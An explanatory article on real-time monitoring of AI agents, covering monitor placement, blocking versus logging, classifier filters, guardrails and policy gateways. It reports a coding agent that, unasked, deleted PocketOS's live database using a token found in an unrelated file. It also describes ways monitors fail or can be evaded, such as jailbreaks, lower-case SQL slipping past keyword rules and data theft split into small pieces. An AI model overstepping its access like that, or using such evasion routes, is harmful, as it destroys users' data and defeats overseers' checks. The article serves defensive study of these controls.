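# Automated real-time monitoring of AI agents' actions

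## Why automatic monitors are needed and where they sit

Automated real-time monitoring of AI agents uses software to examine what an agent does while it works and, in some designs, to stop an action before it takes effect. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. For example, an agent with the right access can clear out an old database, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it. A monitor is a separate program or AI model that examines the agent's inputs, outputs or actions.

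Companies use monitors because agents take more steps than people can follow, and take them with less supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions with Claude models, found that Claude Code, its coding agent, was working on its own for longer than before.

### From the user's request to the machine

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why the login page on a test copy of a website has stopped working. The developer types the request into an application, such as a code editor. The application adds its own instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools, then sends everything to the model service, the computers that run the model. Many companies require calls to models and tools to pass through a program called a gateway, where the company can check and record them.

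The model only returns text and cannot open a file or run a command by itself. When it needs something from outside, it includes a tool call in that text, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives the details of what to run. The first call here might be for the last hundred lines of the website's error log. The application extracts the call from the reply and passes it to the tool, perhaps through another gateway. The tool may be a shell (a program that runs typed commands) on the developer's own machine, or another company's service that takes requests over the internet through an API (an interface for programs). In either case, the operating system on the machine doing the work opens the file or starts the program. The application then adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again for the next step.

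A monitor can sit at several points between the model's choice of an action and the action's effect.

| Place | What a monitor there can see | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The user's request, the steps so far, and each tool call before it goes out | Any tool call that the application sends | What a script does after it starts |
| Gateway | The calls that pass through it, with their details | Any of those calls | Calls that take another route; often the user's purpose |
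| Model service | All text going into the model and coming out | A reply, before it leaves the service | The effect of an action, until its result comes back |
| Tool | The exact request and the password or key that came with it | The operation itself, by refusing it, delaying it or demanding confirmation | The reason for the request; often, whether a person or an agent sent it |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, network connections made | Any of these, on that one machine | The purpose of the work; anything on another company's machines |

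Many applications also ask the user to approve certain steps before the agent takes them. But people who see many such prompts come to approve them by habit.

A monitor close to the user has more information about an action's purpose, but less about its effect, than one close to the machine. If the agent in the example tries to delete a folder of customer records, the operating system registers an ordinary deletion, one of thousands that day. Only a monitor with access to the developer's request can establish that repairing a login page does not require the deletion. But when a tool call starts a script with a harmless name, the application's monitor may have little information beyond that name, while the operating system registers every file the script removes.

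### Logging, alerting and blocking

A monitor in any of these places can stop an action only if the action has to wait for it. Logging records actions for later review but cannot prevent them, so with logging alone, the developer finds out on Monday which command emptied the folder. An alert prompts a person or another system to respond to something a monitor has found, but the agent carries on with its next step in the meantime. A blocking check must finish before an action runs, and can prevent it.

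Blocking is the only one of the three that can save the folder, but it also disrupts the agent's work the most. Each check adds latency, a delay to the action, to harmless steps as well as dangerous ones. A mistaken block interrupts legitimate work, while a mistaken log entry does almost no harm.

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Many monitors score each action and compare the score with a threshold. Whoever runs the monitor can usually lower one rate by moving the threshold, but this raises the other.

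Because dangerous actions are rare, even a monitor with a low false positive rate can block far more harmless actions than dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of a million actions are dangerous, and that a monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. It would catch 90 of the dangerous actions and miss 10. It would also block 9,999 harmless actions, so about 99% of its blocks would be mistakes. A team dealing with that many mistaken blocks would probably switch the monitor from blocking to logging within a week.

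### How fast agents act, and how many there are

Most agents that use a language model to choose commands take seconds per step, although AI is commonly said to act in milliseconds. The command itself often does run that fast, for example when a computer deletes a small file or answers a simple database query. Choosing the command takes much longer, because the model has to process the conversation and then generate its reply a fragment at a time. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, measured 3.75 seconds per step for an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Other models and tasks will give different figures.

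An agent that takes a step every 3.75 seconds takes 16 steps a minute. A person can watch steps at that pace but can hardly judge them. If judging one step takes ten seconds, keeping up with a single agent that works without pause requires between two and three reviewers.

The number of agents then multiplies the problem. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform for research and engineering, according to company figures that Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reported in September. What follows is an illustration built on that number, and does not describe how Anthropic reviews anything:

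- One agent at 3.75 seconds a step takes 960 steps an hour.
- If 30,000 agents all worked without pause, they would take 28.8 million steps an hour.
- A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each step gets through 360 an hour, so reviewing everything would need 80,000 reviewers at their desks at the same time.
- Reviewing 1% of the steps would need 800.

Real agents pause while tests run and other programs finish, so 28.8 million is a ceiling. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. A billion decisions over the 744 hours of that month is about 1.3 million an hour, roughly a twentieth of that ceiling. This estimate may be too low, since the billion may not cover every decision and a "decision" may not correspond to a step. Even at that rate, reviewing each decision for ten seconds would require about 3,700 people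 on duty at all hours.

Reviewing 1% of actions looks feasible on either estimate, since it would take 800 people on the higher one and fewer than 40 on the lower. But this only helps if the 1% includes the dangerous actions. With a random sample, reviewers would not read 99 out of every 100 dangerous actions. Choosing the sample well requires examining every action first, and at these volumes only software can do that.

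Anthropic uses both an online and an offline monitor. The online monitor checks every action on the platform before it runs, usually within seconds, as Raj reported. This check blocks the action until it finishes, and may take about as long as the model's own step. The offline monitor reviews actions that agents have already taken. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that it flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. Software selects about 50 of the most serious cases each week for a person to read, which is about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts.

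The online monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. This figure, like the others, comes from the company itself. Nearly all the decisions were presumably harmless, so the blocking step's false positive rate cannot be much higher than one in 47,000, even if every block was a mistake. The false negative rate cannot be worked out from this figure, because it does not count the dangerous actions that went through.

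### How much happens before a stop

Where a monitor sends alerts and does not block, the agent keeps working until somebody or something intervenes. A simple formula gives the number of actions it completes in the meantime:

actions completed before the stop = rate × (time to detect + time to respond)

If an agent takes 16 steps a minute, the monitor raises an alert one minute after the first bad step, and an engineer needs four more minutes to read the alert and shut the agent down, the agent completes 80 actions in that time. A hundred agents with the same fault complete 8,000. Saving a minute on response prevents as many actions as saving a minute on detection, which is easy to forget when detection is automatic and response depends on an engineer who may be asleep. The formula also assumes that the monitor detects the problem, whereas for a false negative the time to detect has no upper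 limit.

A single step can do many things, so an agent's effects can occur much faster than its steps. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported a developer's allegation that Claude Code had deleted files on that scale; Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, covered the same incident. If the allegation is accurate, the deletions ran at about 466 files a second, or one every two milliseconds. No model chooses actions that fast. At 3.75 seconds a step, 103 seconds is time for about 27 steps, so a small number of commands must have removed thousands of files each, and the milliseconds in the popular claim describe the speed of the commands.

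For that incident, the rate in the formula should be files per second. If a monitor had noticed the deletions and killed the running command within ten seconds, the developer would have lost about 4,700 files and kept about 43,000. A person who needed two minutes to react would have saved none. Faster detection helps in cases like this because the harm builds up file by file.

### The PocketOS deletion

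Sometimes the harm happens all at once. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote the next day that the deletion took one request and nine seconds, in a post quoted by Cape Argus (2026).

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from the company Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy kept separate from the live system, when it found credentials that did not match. According to Crane in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, nobody had asked it to delete anything. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and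 the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* adds that Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The volume held both the live database and its backups.

Most of the press coverage rests on Crane's posts. Crane blamed Railway, but Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches his on the essentials. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, the token gave access to the entire account, and the deletion ran immediately with no way to undo it. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice of access obvious. This agreement is better evidence than the "confession" in many headlines, which was a list of the rules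 the agent had broken, produced when Crane asked it for an explanation. A log of the commands is also more reliable than such an answer, because a model composes the answer after the event from the conversation in front of it, and it might not describe what led to the deletion.

By the formula, this incident counts as one action. The count would have been the same if an alert had fired after one second and an engineer had responded a second later, because the request had already been sent. Crane reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick, but more than sixty times as long as the deletion took. Because the formula counts all actions equally, it doesn't measure the damage when the first action does all of it. Only a check before the action runs can prevent that damage.

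A monitor could have sat at several of the places in the table above. The application had both the command and the developer's task, and could have held the command for approval. Besides Cursor's own safeguards, PocketOS had written safety rules there, in the project's configuration. Such rules are instructions that the model can fail to follow, and Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concluded that they do not work as enforceable controls. The model service also had the command, in the text of the reply. A gateway placed only in front of the fixed set of tools that Railway offers agents would have missed the command, because the agent bypassed those tools and sent its request straight to the API. The operating system on the developer's machine could have registered a common program opening an encrypted connection to the company's usual cloud provider,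 which would not have looked suspicious.

That leaves the tool, Railway's API. It received the full request, including the word for deleting a volume, and checked that the token was valid. Abdelwahab writes that it treated the request exactly as it would one from an automated script. This design was reasonable for years, because somebody had written each script and decided in advance what it should delete. Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their storage, already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the API had no such delay.

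More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. The newest backup he could use himself was three months old. However, Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters such as a data centre failure. By 27 April it had restored the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). PocketOS's customers had meanwhile gone without their recent bookings.

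Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends partly on the system that receives it. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API would now also stay recoverable for 48 hours. This gives people two days to notice a mistaken deletion, although it doesn't detect or block one. Within those two days, the speed of detection and response matters again, because someone who reads the log the next morning can still recover the volume. This works for storage because the provider can keep a copy. An email that an agent has sent to a customer is already in someone else's inbox, so it has to be checked before it is sent.

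## Filters on the text going into and out of a model

An email that an agent writes leaves the model as text, like any other tool call, so the company running the model service can filter it before an application sends it. Companies designed most of these filters for chatbots, to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon or insulting a customer. The same kind of filter now runs on agents, where it catches some dangers but cannot recognise others.

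Prompts are easier to filter than outputs because they arrive complete. A filter can read the whole prompt before the model starts, and the user notices only a slightly longer wait. Microsoft says that on Azure, its cloud platform, a prompt that fails the check produces an error instead of an answer.

Answers are harder to check because a model writes them one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Most chat services stream the answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so the user can start reading before the model has finished. A filter must either wait for the complete answer, which makes the user wait too, or judge unfinished text.

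### Holding, halting and showing first

A service can filter streamed output in three ways. It can hold the text in a buffer, check it, and send only what passes. It can score the answer after every token and stop the stream when the score crosses a threshold. Or it can show the text immediately, check it shortly afterward, and stop the stream if the filter finds a problem.

In this example, a dangerous passage starts at character 1,200 of a 2,000-character answer and runs to the end. The table shows what the user has received by the time the service stops. The 1,000-character lag is the limit Microsoft gives for its own filter, and the other settings are illustrations.

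| Design | Text the user has received | Dangerous text among it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | None | None |
| Hold it in pieces of 500 characters | 1,000 characters | None |
| Halt, with a classifier that needs 60 characters of the passage to become confident | 1,260 characters | 60 characters |
| Show first, with a filter up to 1,000 characters behind | Up to all 2,000 characters | Up to 800 characters |

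Holding the answer in pieces is a little less safe than it looks in the table. If the passage had started at character 980, the second piece would have included only its first 20 characters, and the filter would probably have let them through.

If a filter stops a model's output 60 characters into a recipe for a poison, the text already shown is of little use to a reader, but 800 characters may be most of the recipe. With tool calls, however, even 60 characters can be too late, because a command that deletes a folder can be shorter than that. The filter can then stop the command in time only if the application waits for the complete call and the filter's result before running anything.

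### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes a filter that can halt a model's output. It uses two classifiers around a Claude model, one that reads the prompt and one that reads the answer as the model writes it. They were designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and above all universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a given field. The field in this case was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

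The team generated most of the training data with language models, starting from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemistry, the list permits explanations of high-school material and restricts content about purifying controlled chemicals. A model trained only to be helpful then wrote questions for each kind of content, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team translated and paraphrased these for variety and added attack attempts written by another model. They also added harmless text from contractors so that the classifiers would not learn to refuse ordinary questions. When a new danger comes up, they can edit the list and generate the data again.

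After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, given only what the model has written so far:

p(harmful answer | token 1, token 2, ... token k)

The service stops the stream at the first token where this probability exceeds the threshold. It cannot undo a stop, so the outcome depends on the highest probability so far, not the latest one. The team trained the classifier partly on that running maximum. The service is more likely to stop a long answer by mistake, since each extra token adds another chance of error.

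The published results come from two versions of the system. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions, even with half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which would have made it useless as a product.

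The improved version was far more practical. On a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. But the evidence that it resists jailbreaks is weaker, because it comes from automated tests rather than thousands of hours of human attacks. In those tests, the model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts with classifiers and 14% without them.

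One report on the prototype appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but the team traced the problem to the software around the classifier. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer almost immediately, but the software sent up to 128 more tokens after the flag. In the earlier formula, this delay counts as response time rather than detection time.

### A cheap check first, then a costly one

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together, because some answers look harmless without the question. Running this classifier on every exchange took about 50% more compute than the earlier pair. To reduce this, the team built a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a check that uses more.

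The low-compute check is a linear probe. A model computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for every token it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it reuses computation the model has already done. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe also averages its score over recent tokens, so one odd word does not stop an answer.

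When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, which the team trained from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system can tolerate frequent false alarms from the probe because a high score triggers a second check rather than a refusal. In December 2025, the team ran the cascade in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a million exchanges would lead to about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. More than 99% of the probe's escalations would therefore end without a refusal, and users would not notice them.

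The team compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, earlier pair = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
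| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with the probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in added compute is the best supported of these results. Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% to compute, which is consistent with the calculation that 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%.

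Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for their final design and 0.073% for the earlier one, a fall of about a third. They also compare the 0.05% with a figure of 0.38% from 2025, which makes the fall look larger. But the 2025 figure counted conversations, each of which can contain several queries, and came from classifiers with different thresholds. Two designs that needed more compute than the final one refused even less.

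Even at a rate of 0.05%, an agent making 960 requests an hour would be wrongly refused about once every two hours. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in refusals on chemistry questions, so a coding agent would probably be refused less often than this, and an agent in a chemistry laboratory much more often.

The red-team results are good but rest on small numbers. In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, no single attack drew detailed answers to all eight questions. At the earlier pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Attempts are not quite independent, but if they were, that many at that rate would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The differences between the three newer designs are too small to rank them by strength.

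Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two separate classifiers but, according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The programme therefore measures only how hard a system is to break for the people who took part in it.

### Filters on Anthropic's models in late 2026

Anthropic now has classifiers on most of its current models. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, lists Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 among the models whose classifiers can decline a request. When a classifier declines one, the application receives a normal response with a refusal marker and the policy area. The application can usually get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model.

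In some cases the switch is automatic. Anthropic explained in August 2026 that when a biology classifier fires on Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a narrow set of higher-risk requests on Opus 5 and 5.5 either go to a less capable model or get no answer.

This makes a false positive less harmful, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. In return, Anthropic accepts many false positives. It tells users of Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and does not recommend the models for professional biology research. The 0.05% measured on Sonnet 4.5's general traffic clearly can't be used to estimate rates in those fields.

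Spokes Wiki's *Claude API*, a third party's notes on the documentation, points out that a refusal is not an error and can arrive in the middle of an answer. An agent application that ignores the refusal marker could mistake half a plan for the whole plan and start carrying it out.

### What Amazon and Microsoft give up for speed

Amazon and Microsoft let their customers choose whether filters check text before or after it is shown. Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS for running AI models, has a set of filters called Guardrails. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Guardrails runs in synchronous mode by default, holding one or more chunks of the answer and scanning them before sending them on, which delays every chunk. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background. If the scan finds a problem,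 Guardrails blocks later chunks, but the user keeps the ones already sent.

The asynchronous mode also cannot mask sensitive information, because masking has to replace details such as card numbers with placeholders before the user receives the text. A company that relies on masking to keep customers' details out of its answers loses that protection when it switches to this mode.

Azure works similarly. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a default mode that holds text and releases it in checked chunks, and an alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, that sends each token immediately. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal a problem within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or around 170 words of English. AWS's description of its asynchronous mode gives no such limit.

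A user can receive a lot of text before a filter blocks an answer. In Microsoft's sample, the user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the song begins to appear on the screen. The stream stops when the filter flags characters 65 to 1,056, but the service has already sent all 991 of them. Microsoft advises developers to remove such text from the screen when the filter's message arrives, though the user may already have read or copied it. Material that the filter flags late also might not qualify for Microsoft's commitment to protect customers against copyright claims.

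Microsoft introduced the filter in November 2023 for approved customers only, but any customer can now switch it on. Microsoft recommends the default for public chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the asynchronous option for uses such as internal development tools. That advice is sensible when a programmer reads the output but riskier when a coding agent runs it, because most commands are far shorter than 1,000 characters, and an application that ran each one on arrival could finish several before the signal came.

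Changing the size of the pieces is a less drastic way to reduce the delay. For agents on Bedrock, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of one check every 50 characters, so a 3,000-character answer needs 60 checks. With 500-character pieces it would need six, but the user would wait longer for each piece. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the documentation for a gateway product that passes text to Amazon's filters, describes the same tradeoff, in which small buffers allow bad text to be rejected sooner but require more calls to the filter.

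Developers may change the filter's mode to reduce the delay and think about safety afterwards. Vercel's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page about responses that arrive slowly and in big chunks, includes other users' fix of switching the filter to asynchronous mode.

### Guardrails that run alongside an agent

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, offers the same choice at the level of the whole agent. A developer can attach an input guardrail, which checks the user's request, often with a small, cheap model. If the request fails the check, the guardrail raises an error and the agent stops.

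By default, the guardrail and the agent start at the same time. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have run tools by the time the guardrail triggers. Setting `runInParallel: false` makes the guardrail a blocking check, so the agent waits until the guardrail has finished.

A guardrail running in parallel with the model can stop a tool call only if it finishes before the call goes out. Suppose the model takes 3.75 seconds to choose its first tool call, the time per step that Chen, Hu and Wang measured for GPT-5.5. A guardrail that takes two seconds finishes before the call, so running it in parallel saves two seconds without added risk. If the guardrail takes five seconds under heavy load, the tool call goes out 1.25 seconds before the guardrail triggers. The error still prevents the next step, but if the first call was a deletion like the one at PocketOS, the data has already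 been deleted.

Running the guardrail in parallel also saves proportionally less time for an agent than for a chatbot. An input guardrail runs once, on the original request. A two-second delay before every reply would annoy someone chatting. But an agent that takes 100 steps at 3.75 seconds each works for more than six minutes, so a two-second delay at the start adds only about half a percent. Parallel running, the default, therefore seems a poor choice for an agent that can change or delete data. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends the blocking mode whenever the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high.

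Neither mode helps with problems that begin later in the work. In a chain of agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final answer. An agent may also come across a prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or file and meant to redirect it) at, say, step 40, long after the input guardrail has finished. To catch this, a developer has to add checks on either the material the agent reads or the calls it makes. In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced a way to run prompt-attack detection on its own, so an application could check each document before the model receives it.

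A check can also crash or time out. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI's guide recommends that the system fail closed, blocking the action if the reviewer does not respond. The company's separate Guardrails library fails open by default, so the agent continues when a check cannot run unless the developer has turned on a strict setting. A developer who doesn't know about this setting might not notice that a guardrail has stopped working.

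### Facts that are not in the text

All these filters classify text by its subject or by what it is meant to make a model do. The new checks from AWS, for example, cover hate, violence, sexual content, insults, misconduct, prompt attacks, and personal data. A request to delete a storage volume falls under none of these categories, and it shouldn't, because deleting volumes is ordinary work.

The command `delete volume 7f3a` is the same whether 7f3a is a test copy made that morning or a car rental business's only database. To distinguish these cases, a monitor needs information about which systems are live, what the agent's token allows, and whether a backup exists elsewhere. That information is in the company's records, so a larger or better-trained classifier would not help if it received only the command. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers only in a chatbot setting and left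 open how well they would work elsewhere.

A classifier that was also given the user's request would do better in some cases, such as the login page repair. Anthropic uses a model in this way to approve actions in Claude Code. But if the user had asked the agent to clear out old test volumes, and 7f3a was a live volume with a misleading name, the command would match the request perfectly.

OpenAI's guide calls for a different check in sensitive security work. Before a tool runs, the reviewer compares the target, the details of the call, the identity behind it and the time with an approved written scope, and refuses access to production systems. The guide also advises developers to put such validation next to the tool that causes the effect. A check there receives the exact call and can look up the volume in the company's list of live systems before anything happens to it.

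## Gateways that check tool calls against rules

Before an agent deletes a volume, an ordinary program can look the volume up in a list without using an AI model. The program can do this in milliseconds and will give the same answer every time. Companies often run such programs in a gateway, because a rule there covers every agent and tool whose calls pass through it.

### One tool call, step by step

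A company's policy for deleting storage volumes might read:

```
For every call to delete_volume:
1. Look up the volume in the company's register of systems.
2. If the register lists it as live, block the call.
3. If the register lists it as a test volume with a backup, allow the call.
4. In every other case, hold the call and ask a person.
```

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old test volumes, and the agent decides to delete volume c210. The application sends the call to the gateway and waits. The gateway finds the volume's identifier in the call's arguments, the details sent with the tool's name. The register lists c210 as a test volume with a backup, so the gateway returns "allow" and the application runs the deletion.

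The agent then tries to delete 7f3a, the live volume with the misleading name. This call has the same form as the last one and fits the user's request equally well. But the register lists 7f3a as live, so the gateway blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent, which can carry on with the other volumes. For both calls, the gateway logs the time, the agent, the arguments, the verdict and the rule it applied.

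Rule 4 applies when a volume is missing from the register or the register does not respond, so the policy does not fail open. But the rule does not protect against a wrong entry. If someone had registered 7f3a as a test volume with a backup, the gateway would have allowed the deletion.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a working gateway of this kind. A developer adds two lines to an agent's code, and AEGIS then intercepts the tool calls in the model's replies before the application runs them. It collects all the text in a call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep, because an attacker may hide a command where a simpler check would miss it. It compares that text with 22 patterns for known kinds of attack, then applies the company's own policies. It blocks calls that break a policy, holds other high-risk calls for a person to review, and lets the rest through.

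One of the sample policies makes a database read-only by blocking any query that contains words such as INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or DROP. In the published examples, AEGIS took 4.1 milliseconds to allow a query for the names and email addresses of 50 American customers. It took 6.2 milliseconds to block a query that would have listed all users and then deleted the audit log table.

Rules that match words are easy to write but crude. As printed, this one matches only capital letters, so on its own it would let through the same deletion in lower case, which databases also accept. AEGIS's attack patterns might still catch the lower-case version. The rule would also block a harmless query about a column called LAST_UPDATE.

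When AEGIS holds a tool call for human review, the agent stops. The application checks every two seconds, for up to five minutes, whether someone has decided. In one example, an agent tries to shut down part of a running server, and a reviewer receives the full command, the reason for the warning, and buttons to allow or block the command.

Each log entry carries a digital signature and a hash, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the one used in the next entry, which reveals the edit but cannot prevent it. The hashes alone would not reveal that someone had deleted the newest entries, because no later entry refers to them.

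### What 48 blocked attacks show

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues assembled from published techniques. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false positive rate of 1.2%. In a test of 1,000 calls on a local setup, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. This delay would hardly slow an agent that needs 3.75 seconds per step.

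A test suite that a gateway's developers choose can show that the software works as designed, meaning that its patterns match the attacks they were written for and that it blocks a call before the call runs. The timing is worth testing because the software around Anthropic's prototype classifier sent up to 128 tokens after a correct flag.

The suite cannot measure what share of real attacks AEGIS would stop, because the same people chose both the patterns and the attacks from the same body of known techniques. If the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a perfect score would still be compatible with a false negative rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence, but they weren't, so even that limit doesn't apply. Only two of the 48 tested data theft, for which AEGIS has a single pattern that matches transfers of more than 5 kilobytes to an outside address. An attacker could send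 the data in 4-kilobyte pieces and would then have to get past only the separate pattern for personal details.

The false positive rate depends just as much on the choice of calls. All six false positives were ordinary database queries containing the word OR, which attackers also use to make a query return more than it should. An agent that often writes such queries would trigger false positives at a higher rate than the test suggests. The paper lists database queries, file reads, API requests and text processing among the 500 harmless calls, but it does not mention shell commands, which coding agents run often.

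One of AEGIS's patterns matches shell commands that use the common programs curl and wget to contact a web address. It might well have stopped a request like the one that deleted PocketOS's volume, but it might also stop a developer's agent from downloading a file. Even if only 1.2% of calls were stopped by mistake, an agent making 960 calls an hour would be wrongly stopped about every five minutes.

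### Where a value came from

Matching patterns in the text of a call is sometimes not enough to distinguish a safe call from a harmful one. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file and the agent sends money to a new account number, the call looks the same whether the account belongs to the electricity company or an attacker.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) describes a system that records whether the value of each argument in a tool call came from the user, from a source the company trusts (such as a contact list), or from material that outsiders can write (such as incoming email). However an attacker words a prompt injection, any account number in it still has to enter through the outside material.

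Agent-Sentry then uses up to three checks:

1. A small classifier estimates the probability that the call is malicious from 17 features of its history, such as the share of arguments that came from untrusted material. It allows the call below 0.33 and blocks it from 0.66 upward.
2. If the probability falls in between, a program looks up sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, in a list from earlier legitimate work. It allows the call if it can confirm them.
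3. If it cannot, an AI judge reads the user's request and extracts from the untrusted material, and makes the final decision.

In the main test, on 5,380 recorded runs of seven agents, the system blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. The classifier made 96.1% of the decisions, the list 0.8% and the judge 3.1%. When the judge made every decision, it blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of harmless runs. Using the list and the classifier first therefore had little effect on accuracy, although it raised the share of harmless runs blocked from 2.0% to 3.6%.

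The trained system did much worse on tasks it had not been trained on. Sequeira and colleagues also ran it on the original tasks of two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, where it still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. The paper's abstract gives better figures for these benchmarks, 94.3% and 95.1%, but they come from a version that used hand-written rules instead of the classifier and was fitted to and tested on the same runs. When the team used separate runs for fitting and testing, that version blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs.

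Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's model to report where each value came from. It checks some of these reports against the source text, but a model under an attacker's influence could still mislead it. The judge looks for instructions where they don't belong, such as "use this account instead" at the end of an invoice. A forged invoice with the attacker's account number in the normal place contains no such instruction, so the judge may let it through.

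### What the average delay hides

Each judgement takes 1.2 seconds on average, and a typical run in the test contains two calls that need a decision. The judge's average delay per run is:

calls per run × share judged × time per judgement = 2 × 0.031 × 1.2 ≈ 0.07 seconds

If every call went to the judge, the delay would be 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 seconds. The earlier checks avoid about 97% of that delay and add less than a hundredth of a second per run. Anthropic's cascade of a probe and a classifier saves computing power in the same way.

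However, about 97 calls in 100 wait a few milliseconds and the other three wait more than a second, so no call waits 0.07 seconds. If judgements fell at random, about 94% of two-call runs would have none, and the other 6% would lose 1.2 seconds or more. An agent that makes 100 such calls would have a 96% chance of at least one judgement and would lose 3.7 seconds in total, on average.

How often the judge has to decide a call also depends on the agent's task. It decided 1.0% of the banking agent's calls and 15.0% of the shopping agent's, because a shopping agent often has to act on product details from outside sources. At 15%, the average delay is 0.36 seconds per run. With the hand-written rules, the judge had to decide 31% of all calls, which raises the average delay to 0.74 seconds. Someone whose work is unusual could have to wait on most calls without changing the overall average much.

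Averages are especially misleading for setting a time limit. A half-second limit would cut off nearly every judgement, even though it is far above the average of 0.07 seconds. The one-second limit in Microsoft Copilot Studio would do the same if judgements usually take about 1.2 seconds.

The average is the right figure for estimating how much hardware the judge needs. If 30,000 agents ran at the earlier ceiling of 28.8 million steps an hour and every step needed a decision, judging every step would mean about 9,600 judgements running at any moment, while judging 3.1% would mean about 300.

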